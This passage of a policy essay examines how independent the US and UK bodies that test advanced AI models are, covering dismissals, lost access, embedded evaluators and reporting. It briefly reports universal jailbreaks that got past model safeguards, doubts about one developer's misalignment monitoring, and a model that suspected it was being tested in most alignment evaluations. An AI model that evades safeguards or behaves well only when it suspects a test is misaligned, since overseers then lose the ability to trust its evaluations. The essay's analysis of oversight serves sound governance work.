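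Rasser thinks this is closer to capture than a proper regulator would be, because one company's claim, which nobody may have checked, determined what happened to another company's product. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops competing models, so its motives are hard to guess. Others suspected retaliation. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models were used, and Michael had called its chief executive "a liar". Rasser's argument doesn't depend on either theory, because even if the danger was real, the government had no established way to verify it and choose a proportionate response. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers and safeguards against capture.

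### Could Congress still protect a regulator?

For most of a century, Congress could have protected the leaders of such an agency from dismissal. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving one of the reasons the law required. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC's work was mainly like that of a court or a legislature, so its members did not have to answer to the president.

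Trump began to undo this arrangement before the Court did. His order of 18 February 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, required independent regulators to submit their significant rules for White House review and made the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on them. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. Trump thus removed a usual feature of independent agencies without a new law.

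The next month he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". The Supreme Court upheld his right to do so, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, that officials who use this power act for the president, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties.

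Roberts also argued that such agencies were never free of politics. Protection from the president tends to make them more dependent on Congress, and voters can no longer tell whom to blame. This is a reason to doubt that a statute would take politics out of AI oversight.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, thought the ruling would cause chaos and asked why only the Federal Reserve should be exempt. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Court voted 5–4 on the same day to let a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, stay in office while her case continued. The majority justified the exemption by saying that the Federal Reserve resembles two early national banks that presidents did not fully control, a precedent that an AI regulator could not claim.

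How much protection Congress can still give an AI body depends on what the body does.

| What the body would do | Could Congress stop the president from dismissing its head at will? |
|---|---|
| License models, make binding rules or fine developers | Almost certainly not, because these are executive powers |
| Test models for the departments that decide what to do about them | Doubtful, because the testers would be helping the executive branch |
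| Investigate AI and report to Congress | Probably, because the Court left room for bodies that only help Congress |

The third option could work like the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office. The president cannot dismiss that office's head, who serves a 15-year term. Testers in a similar office could publish findings that embarrassed the White House, but they couldn't order a developer to delay a release. They might also struggle to get access to models, since requiring every developer to submit them could count as an executive power. The office would also depend on Congress for money.

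Congress could also protect the work instead of the person. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. Congress might therefore require CAISSI to publish an unclassified summary within 60 days of each evaluation, and to tell Congress whenever anyone outside the unit asks for a change. Whoever stopped the reports in 2026 would then have had to break the law or ask Congress to change it. A hostile director could still order very few evaluations, so the law would need to specify which models the unit must test.

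The testers' jobs may be less secure than before. Most testers are civil servants, whom other laws protect from political dismissal, and the Court did not decide whether its ruling affects those protections. Gillian Metzger, the legal scholar who reviewed Barkow's article, told the ABA Journal that the ruling was broad enough to threaten them, though other precedents still support them.

### Was the Commerce Department the problem?

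If Commerce's wish to help industry had caused the unit's troubles, the pressure should have come from the department and favoured American developers. Part of the record fits this explanation. Lutnick made the unit the point of contact for industry in 2025, and in the review it created a year later, the administration asks companies for a third of the time proposed in the earlier draft.

The department's role in promoting American AI doesn't explain other events well. According to the anonymous accounts, the White House removed Burns because of a quarrel with an American developer. A department that wanted to promote American AI would have had good reason to keep publishing unflattering reports on Chinese models, but those reports also stopped. In June, the department took the harshest action against a developer in the unit's history, making two of the country's best models unavailable to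 everyone.

The White House also promotes AI, so its influence on the unit partly serves that goal. A president who wants to win an AI race has a reason to keep bad news about American models quiet, wherever the testers work. But the halt to publication may have had more to do with secrecy, since the June order moved tests of cyber abilities into a classified process. We can't tell which reason mattered more without seeing the instruction itself.

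A comparison with three other bodies helps a little.

| Body | Under officials who promote the industry it oversees? | Created by statute? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Yes | No | Lost two directors and stopped publishing in 2026 |
| AISI | Yes | No | Moved to the centre of the British government in 2026 and still publishes |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | No | Yes | Lost its quorum in 2025 when the president dismissed three members |
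| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | No | Yes | Stopped nearly all work in 2025 on its acting director's orders |

AISI has no statutory basis and works under ministers who promote AI, but it has kept publishing. The two American bodies with statutes were not responsible for promoting an industry, but the same president's administration still stopped much of their work. In these four cases, the head of government's attitude explains the outcomes better than the host department or the law does. The cases are not a fair sample, because the two statutory bodies are well known because of what happened to them, and many other American agencies kept working normally.

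The law still made some difference. The public knew that Trump had dismissed the privacy board's members, and two of them could sue. The public does not know for certain who silenced CAISSI or why its second director left.

Money probably mattered, because a unit with more testers might have been able to check Amazon's finding quickly. That would have given Lutnick a reason to consult it before he wrote to Anthropic. But a budget as large as AISI's would not have protected the unit from an order to stop publishing.

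Moving CAISI to a department with no duty to promote industry would probably have changed little in 2026, because the president would have directed that department too.

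## Does distance from government cost access, expertise and influence?

AISI has as little legal protection as CAISSI, but its defenders accept that risk because they think distance from ministers would do more harm. They expect a more distant body to see fewer unreleased models, recruit fewer good testers and have less effect on decisions. There is now some evidence on each point, because AISI has worked close to ministers since 2023 and private evaluators without that connection test the same companies' models.

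### How AISI reached the Cabinet Office

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of a task force that Rishi Sunak's government set up in April 2023 to assess the risks of advanced AI, find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. That November, ministers moved safety research and testing to the new institute and left the other two tasks with DSIT, as Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023). But the institute was also part of DSIT, so the same ministry remained responsible for both testing AI and promoting it.

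Labour at first planned to move the institute further from government. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology minister, said that a coming AI bill would make it an arm's-length body and turn companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. The government never introduced that bill. In February 2025 Kyle instead renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, said it would not focus on bias or free speech, and gave it a team to study criminal uses of AI. On the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. The testers kept looking for dangerous capabilities, and this core work changed less than the range of harms they studied.

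In July 2026 Andy Burnham abolished DSIT and divided its AI work between two departments. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists most of the moves.

| Function | Before July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models (AISI) | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office, with a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government |
| AI adoption in the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
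| Backing British AI companies (Sovereign AI Unit) | DSIT | Business department |

### Nearer to promotion or further from it?

The move means AISI no longer shares a department with the unit that invests in British AI companies. Those investments give the unit a stake in the companies' release dates.

AISI remains close to people who want the government to use more AI. A buyer has more reason than an investor to support testing, since a ministry that plans to give an AI assistant to thousands of officials should want to know whether it leaks their data. But a minister who has already promised savings from that assistant may not want the result published. The Taskforce adds to this pressure, because its purpose is to lead the government's AI strategy and find opportunities for growth and better public services.

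The separation also looks weaker at ministerial level, because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds posts in both departments. AISI is now closer to the prime minister, which could help it be heard but also makes it easier for the prime minister's staff to pressure it.

Jade Leung's jobs show how much the two sides overlap. Until the end of September 2026, Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In the announcement, Narayan credited Leung with building AISI and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres.

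The new arrangement is an improvement, because Leung's role at the Taskforce covers security rather than the whole of AI policy. It also gives the Taskforce somebody who understands the tests. But Leung, who is AISI's vice-chair, now helps to shape a strategy that a poor test result could reflect badly on. Barring Leung from decisions about publishing such results would solve most of this problem.

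Overall, AISI is somewhat further than before from promoting particular companies, but about as close to promoting AI in general. Its *Our Research Agenda* begins with AI's contribution to economic growth and then turns to security risks. That may only reflect how government units usually write, but a regulator with a safety-only mandate would have no reason to start with growth.

### Access that developers can refuse

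The companies at Sunak's AI summit in November 2023 agreed that governments could test their models before release. Six months later, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access. It asked the government to name any that had refused. The institute had the prime minister's personal support at the time, so closeness to government was evidently not enough to secure access.

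Access then improved. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, some of them after release. In 2026 it had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from public release. That April it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

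No law required any of this, so a developer can decide which version of a model to share, for how long, and whether to remove the safeguards so that testers can see what the model does without them. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. The MPs warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

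If AISI ran the review in the release-date example, it could ask the champion on day 25 for six more weeks, and the champion could refuse. AISI could then go to the minister, who could make the same request with more authority but no power under AI law to enforce it.

### What happened when the White House objected

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). This loss of access had little to do with AISI's own conduct. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models in future.

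On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said this was because the developers were American companies and the administration wanted to secure US systems before it let partners see the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, was also among the officials reportedly behind the halt to CAISSI's reports.

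The request reportedly covered several models that the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*). AISI could still test the public versions, as any customer could, but it could no longer find flaws in time for the developers to fix them before release.

The White House reversed its position in October. Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Narayan partly credited a summit King Charles had hosted for ministers and technology executives. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

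*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer for Anthropic's models, since by 9 September the company had released Mythos 5.1 without a British test. Access did resume in practice, and in December AISI published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had launched in November.

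This episode gives some support to the argument that AISI should be close to ministers. A cabinet-level politician apparently helped change the White House's mind, which the head of a small regulator would have struggled to do. But Narayan could have lobbied just as hard for a statutory body. Britain's medicines and financial regulators make their daily decisions independently of ministers, and ministers still speak up for them abroad. AISI needed a government willing to help it, and a government can do that without controlling AISI's staff or reports.

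### Staff, pay and movement to and from companies

AISI employs more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). It calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. According to the Associated Press, its budget is about eight times CAISSI's, or roughly $80 million a year. The latest Budget added £500 million for cyber defence, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the government has not said how much AISI will get.

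The institute recruits well despite paying less than the companies it tests. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, including a special allowance on top of civil service pay. That is high for a government job but low for an experienced researcher at a leading AI company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count recruiting top technical people among the institute's main successes.

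A more distant body would not necessarily do worse. The FCA is funded by a levy on financial firms and sets its own salaries, without having to follow civil service scales. A statutory AISI could have the same freedom, and might even find recruitment easier if candidates believed that no minister could suppress their work. Moving AISI further from government would still risk losing some of its current testers, and it has already been reorganised once in 2026.

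Access probably matters more to recruits than the institute's legal form does. A researcher who takes a pay cut to study unreleased models has less reason to stay if that access ends. Good testers also give companies a reason to share their models, because the companies learn from the results. A long loss of access could therefore weaken AISI's expertise and make access harder to regain, but seventeen days was too short to test this.

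AISI depends on people who have worked in the industry and know how developers build and test models. Leung came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of AISI's staff will later work for developers, and a tester who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to embarrass it. Secondments, in which a company lends an employee for a fixed period, would bring more current knowledge but create a stronger conflict of interest, because the tester would already have a job to return to.

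MPs raised a related concern in September 2026 about Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister who had written the government's plan for AI growth. Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, the state agency that funds high-risk research. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what checks the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and how it would stop Anthropic from benefiting from commercially valuable information Clifford learned at ARIA.

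Clifford's case shows that a small circle of people moves between British AI policy, public research funding and the leading developers. It is not evidence that Anthropic influenced AISI's tests, because Clifford did not run them. Requiring former staff to wait before joining a company they tested would help more than making AISI a statutory body, which would not widen the circle.

### What developers changed after tests

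AISI's clearest influence has been in getting technical flaws fixed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. In September 2025, OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. The same month, Anthropic said that AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any forbidden subject, and that the company had redesigned part of its defences instead of only blocking that method.

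These accounts come from the companies, which have a reason to describe their dealings with a government tester as productive. Still, the examples are specific, and a developer gains little by inventing a flaw in its own safeguards. The examples also support the argument for cooperation, because a company may show a friendly tester how its defences work, which lets the tester find deeper problems than an outsider could.

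AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives a rough measure of progress in safeguards. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. They eventually broke the safeguards of every system they tested. AISI probably contributed to the improvement, but developers had other reasons to strengthen their safeguards, including their own safety policies and fear of bad publicity.

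The fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic described did not require them to give up a launch. Neither company reported postponing a release because AISI had asked for more time. This kind of influence would help much less on day 25, when granting the testers' request would cost the champion six weeks of sales.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI also advises ministers, mostly in private. It made an exception in autumn 2026, when its two directors wrote a four-page letter to Burnham about the pace of AI development (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to senior MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the exchange.

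The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without humans. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

Burnham responded within a day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and four principles for an international agreement:

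- People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham wants other countries to agree to these during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting. At home, he asked companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with independent testing, but did not oblige them to accept it.

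This is impressive access to a prime minister, and few regulators could expect such a quick response. But AISI was only one of several influences. Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. He told the MPs that his statement came from those conversations, talks with other leaders, and AISI.

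The letter is also weak evidence that AISI can publish what it likes. Burnham asked AISI to publish, and the warning supported an announcement he wanted to make. The letter did not criticise any minister, and the passages he read out did not name any company. A harder test would be publishing a warning that an assistant the government had just bought was unsafe, or that the prime minister's own AI strategy was making matters worse.

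Parliament gives AISI another way to reach the public. In October it appeared before the business committee on the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, whom MPs had questioned about their work with the institute (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). But AISI's representatives sat beside senior government officials, where it is harder to disagree with them.

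### Evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators now have closer contact with developers than AISI is known to have. In October 2026 Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors station inside large banks. In November OpenAI named METR and three others in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, a safety laboratory; Transluce, a non-profit research group; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

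| | AISI | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Part of the Cabinet Office | Private non-profit | Private organisations |
| Access | Models before release, as agreed with each developer | Like an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| Right to publish | No statutory right, though it publishes often | Anthropic cannot veto reports | They publish independently |
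| What the developer may hold back | Whatever it does not agree to share | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also ask for delays |
| Who could end the access | The developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |

An evaluator inside a company can notice problems long before there is a finished model to test. In the release-date example, embedded testers might have learned about the weak safeguards months before day 1. They could also watch how the developer uses a model internally, which a pre-release test does not cover, and they would not need a minister's goodwill to do either.

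METR has already criticised a developer that gives it access. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, it published a review of the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

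The public version of the review left out examples that had led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers learned METR's conclusion but could not check it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted a lot of an evaluator's evidence, and asked whether companies would accept the four principles. Burnham replied that some in the industry were asking for governments to intervene, but he did not address the redactions.

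Embedded evaluators are further from ministers but closer to the companies, which wrote the terms. A developer can choose evaluators it trusts, decline to renew an agreement, or limit the scope to subjects on which it expects to do well. A government body can at least warn people who could change the law. Burnham's principle on independent checks may combine the two approaches, since he told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". If AISI's staff did this work, a statute could give them a right to publish, which METR has only by agreement.

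### What does access depend on?

Closeness to ministers cannot be the main explanation for access. AISI was close to ministers in early 2024, when MPs heard that some developers were limiting its access, and even closer in September 2026, when it stopped receiving the models. METR does not answer to a minister, yet it got deeper access from Anthropic. Closeness may help start a relationship, especially when a company also wants something from the government. In July 2025, for example, the government signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered investment in Britain, the use of AI in public services, and closer sharing of technical information with AISI. But a company that cooperates to get contracts may cooperate less when it no longer needs them.

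Technical skill explains more of the access that testers get. Developers learn from good testers, and AISI's access grew as it hired more of them. Skill also accounts for METR's position. It cannot explain the break in September, because AISI's testers were no less skilled then than in August.

Every example so far, including METR's, has depended on the developer's goodwill, which the developer's own government can override. Anthropic had worked with AISI for years and said in September that it wanted to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible, but it still appears to have done what the White House asked.

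Legal power is the hardest to judge, because AISI has none and the European Commission has been able to demand access to models only since August 2026. A British law would not have resolved the September dispute, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from two governments and might have released their models later in Britain, or not at all. But Washington would then have had to consider the cost to American companies of losing British customers. In the actual dispute, withholding the models from AISI broke no British law and cost the companies no sales.

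### Why ministers have not given AISI legal powers

Ministers usually say existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it, but they have recently added other arguments. In his October speech, Narayan argued that no country can meet the challenges AI poses alone, partly because developers distribute capable models openly across borders. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government would not rely on legislation alone, and he stressed the value of technical expertise.

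The AI Security Institute (AISI) presents itself as the developers' partner. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort to improve standards. This suits a research body, because a company may speak more freely about a failed safeguard to a scientist than to someone who could fine it. Compulsory access might also encourage companies to hand over only what the law demands.

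The business committee accepts that cooperation has been valuable but thinks it is not enough. In its report, it asks for powers over access and a power to stop a release, and says that a government answerable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable. The MPs therefore want AISI's findings to have legal consequences without AISI making the final decision. Lord Tarassenko's bill divided responsibilities in a similar way.

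Parliament could partly address the worry that companies would be less candid with a regulator by leaving the research with AISI and giving another body the power to fine or restrict. It could also limit the power to compel access to cases where a company refuses a reasonable request. Bank supervisors get most of their information by asking for it, and banks answer partly because they know the supervisors could insist. A small AI developer might still find this intimidating, but only a handful of companies would make models advanced enough for the law to cover.

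The international argument is weaker. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. That would make it hard to inspect models that aren't sold in Britain, but Parliament can set conditions for those that are, as it does for foreign cars and medicines. Open models are an exception because people can copy them freely once they are released, so an access law would do little about them unless the developer also wanted to do business in Britain.

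Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access and help British testing companies grow. It would do this by developing its free testing software, Inspect, into an industry standard and by helping to set requirements for firms that test AI for the government. This would give AISI influence that no developer could withdraw. It would also give AISI an industry to promote, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge would require ministers to widen its mandate. AISI might then find it awkward to report that a British testing firm it had helped was doing poor work.

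### Would access survive a damaging report?

The most useful test would be a public finding that a developer strongly disliked. Reports that a model is very good at hacking do not quite qualify, since they also advertise its capabilities. AISI's early reports on weak safeguards do not qualify either, because they did not name the models. In May 2024, for instance, AISI found that all five models it tested were highly vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, but identified them only by colours.

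A better test would be for AISI to declare a named model's safeguards inadequate before release and recommend a delay. Researchers could then see whether the developer submitted its next model as early and with as much detail as before. One case would prove little, because a company might cut testing time to keep up with a rival. Several cases involving different companies would be much more convincing.

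AISI could make the comparison possible by publishing a short record for each model showing when AISI requested and received access, what the developer withheld, and when the model came out. Suppose a developer normally gave AISI and METR 20 days each. If AISI's time fell to five days after a critical report while METR's stayed the same, the developer would probably be punishing AISI. If both fell to five, a rushed launch would be the more likely cause. If neither changed after several critical reports, the argument that AISI has to stay friendly to keep its access would be much weaker.

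METR's experience is mildly encouraging. OpenAI chose METR as an assessor the month after its critical review of Anthropic, though OpenAI may not mind criticism of a competitor. Anthropic's response will be more informative, particularly if METR's staff keep the same access when their agreement is next discussed.

In its December report, AISI named Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment test, which makes good behaviour in such tests less reassuring. The result is uncomfortable for Anthropic, though not an accusation. The terms on which AISI receives the company's next model may give an early indication of whether publishing such results affects its access.
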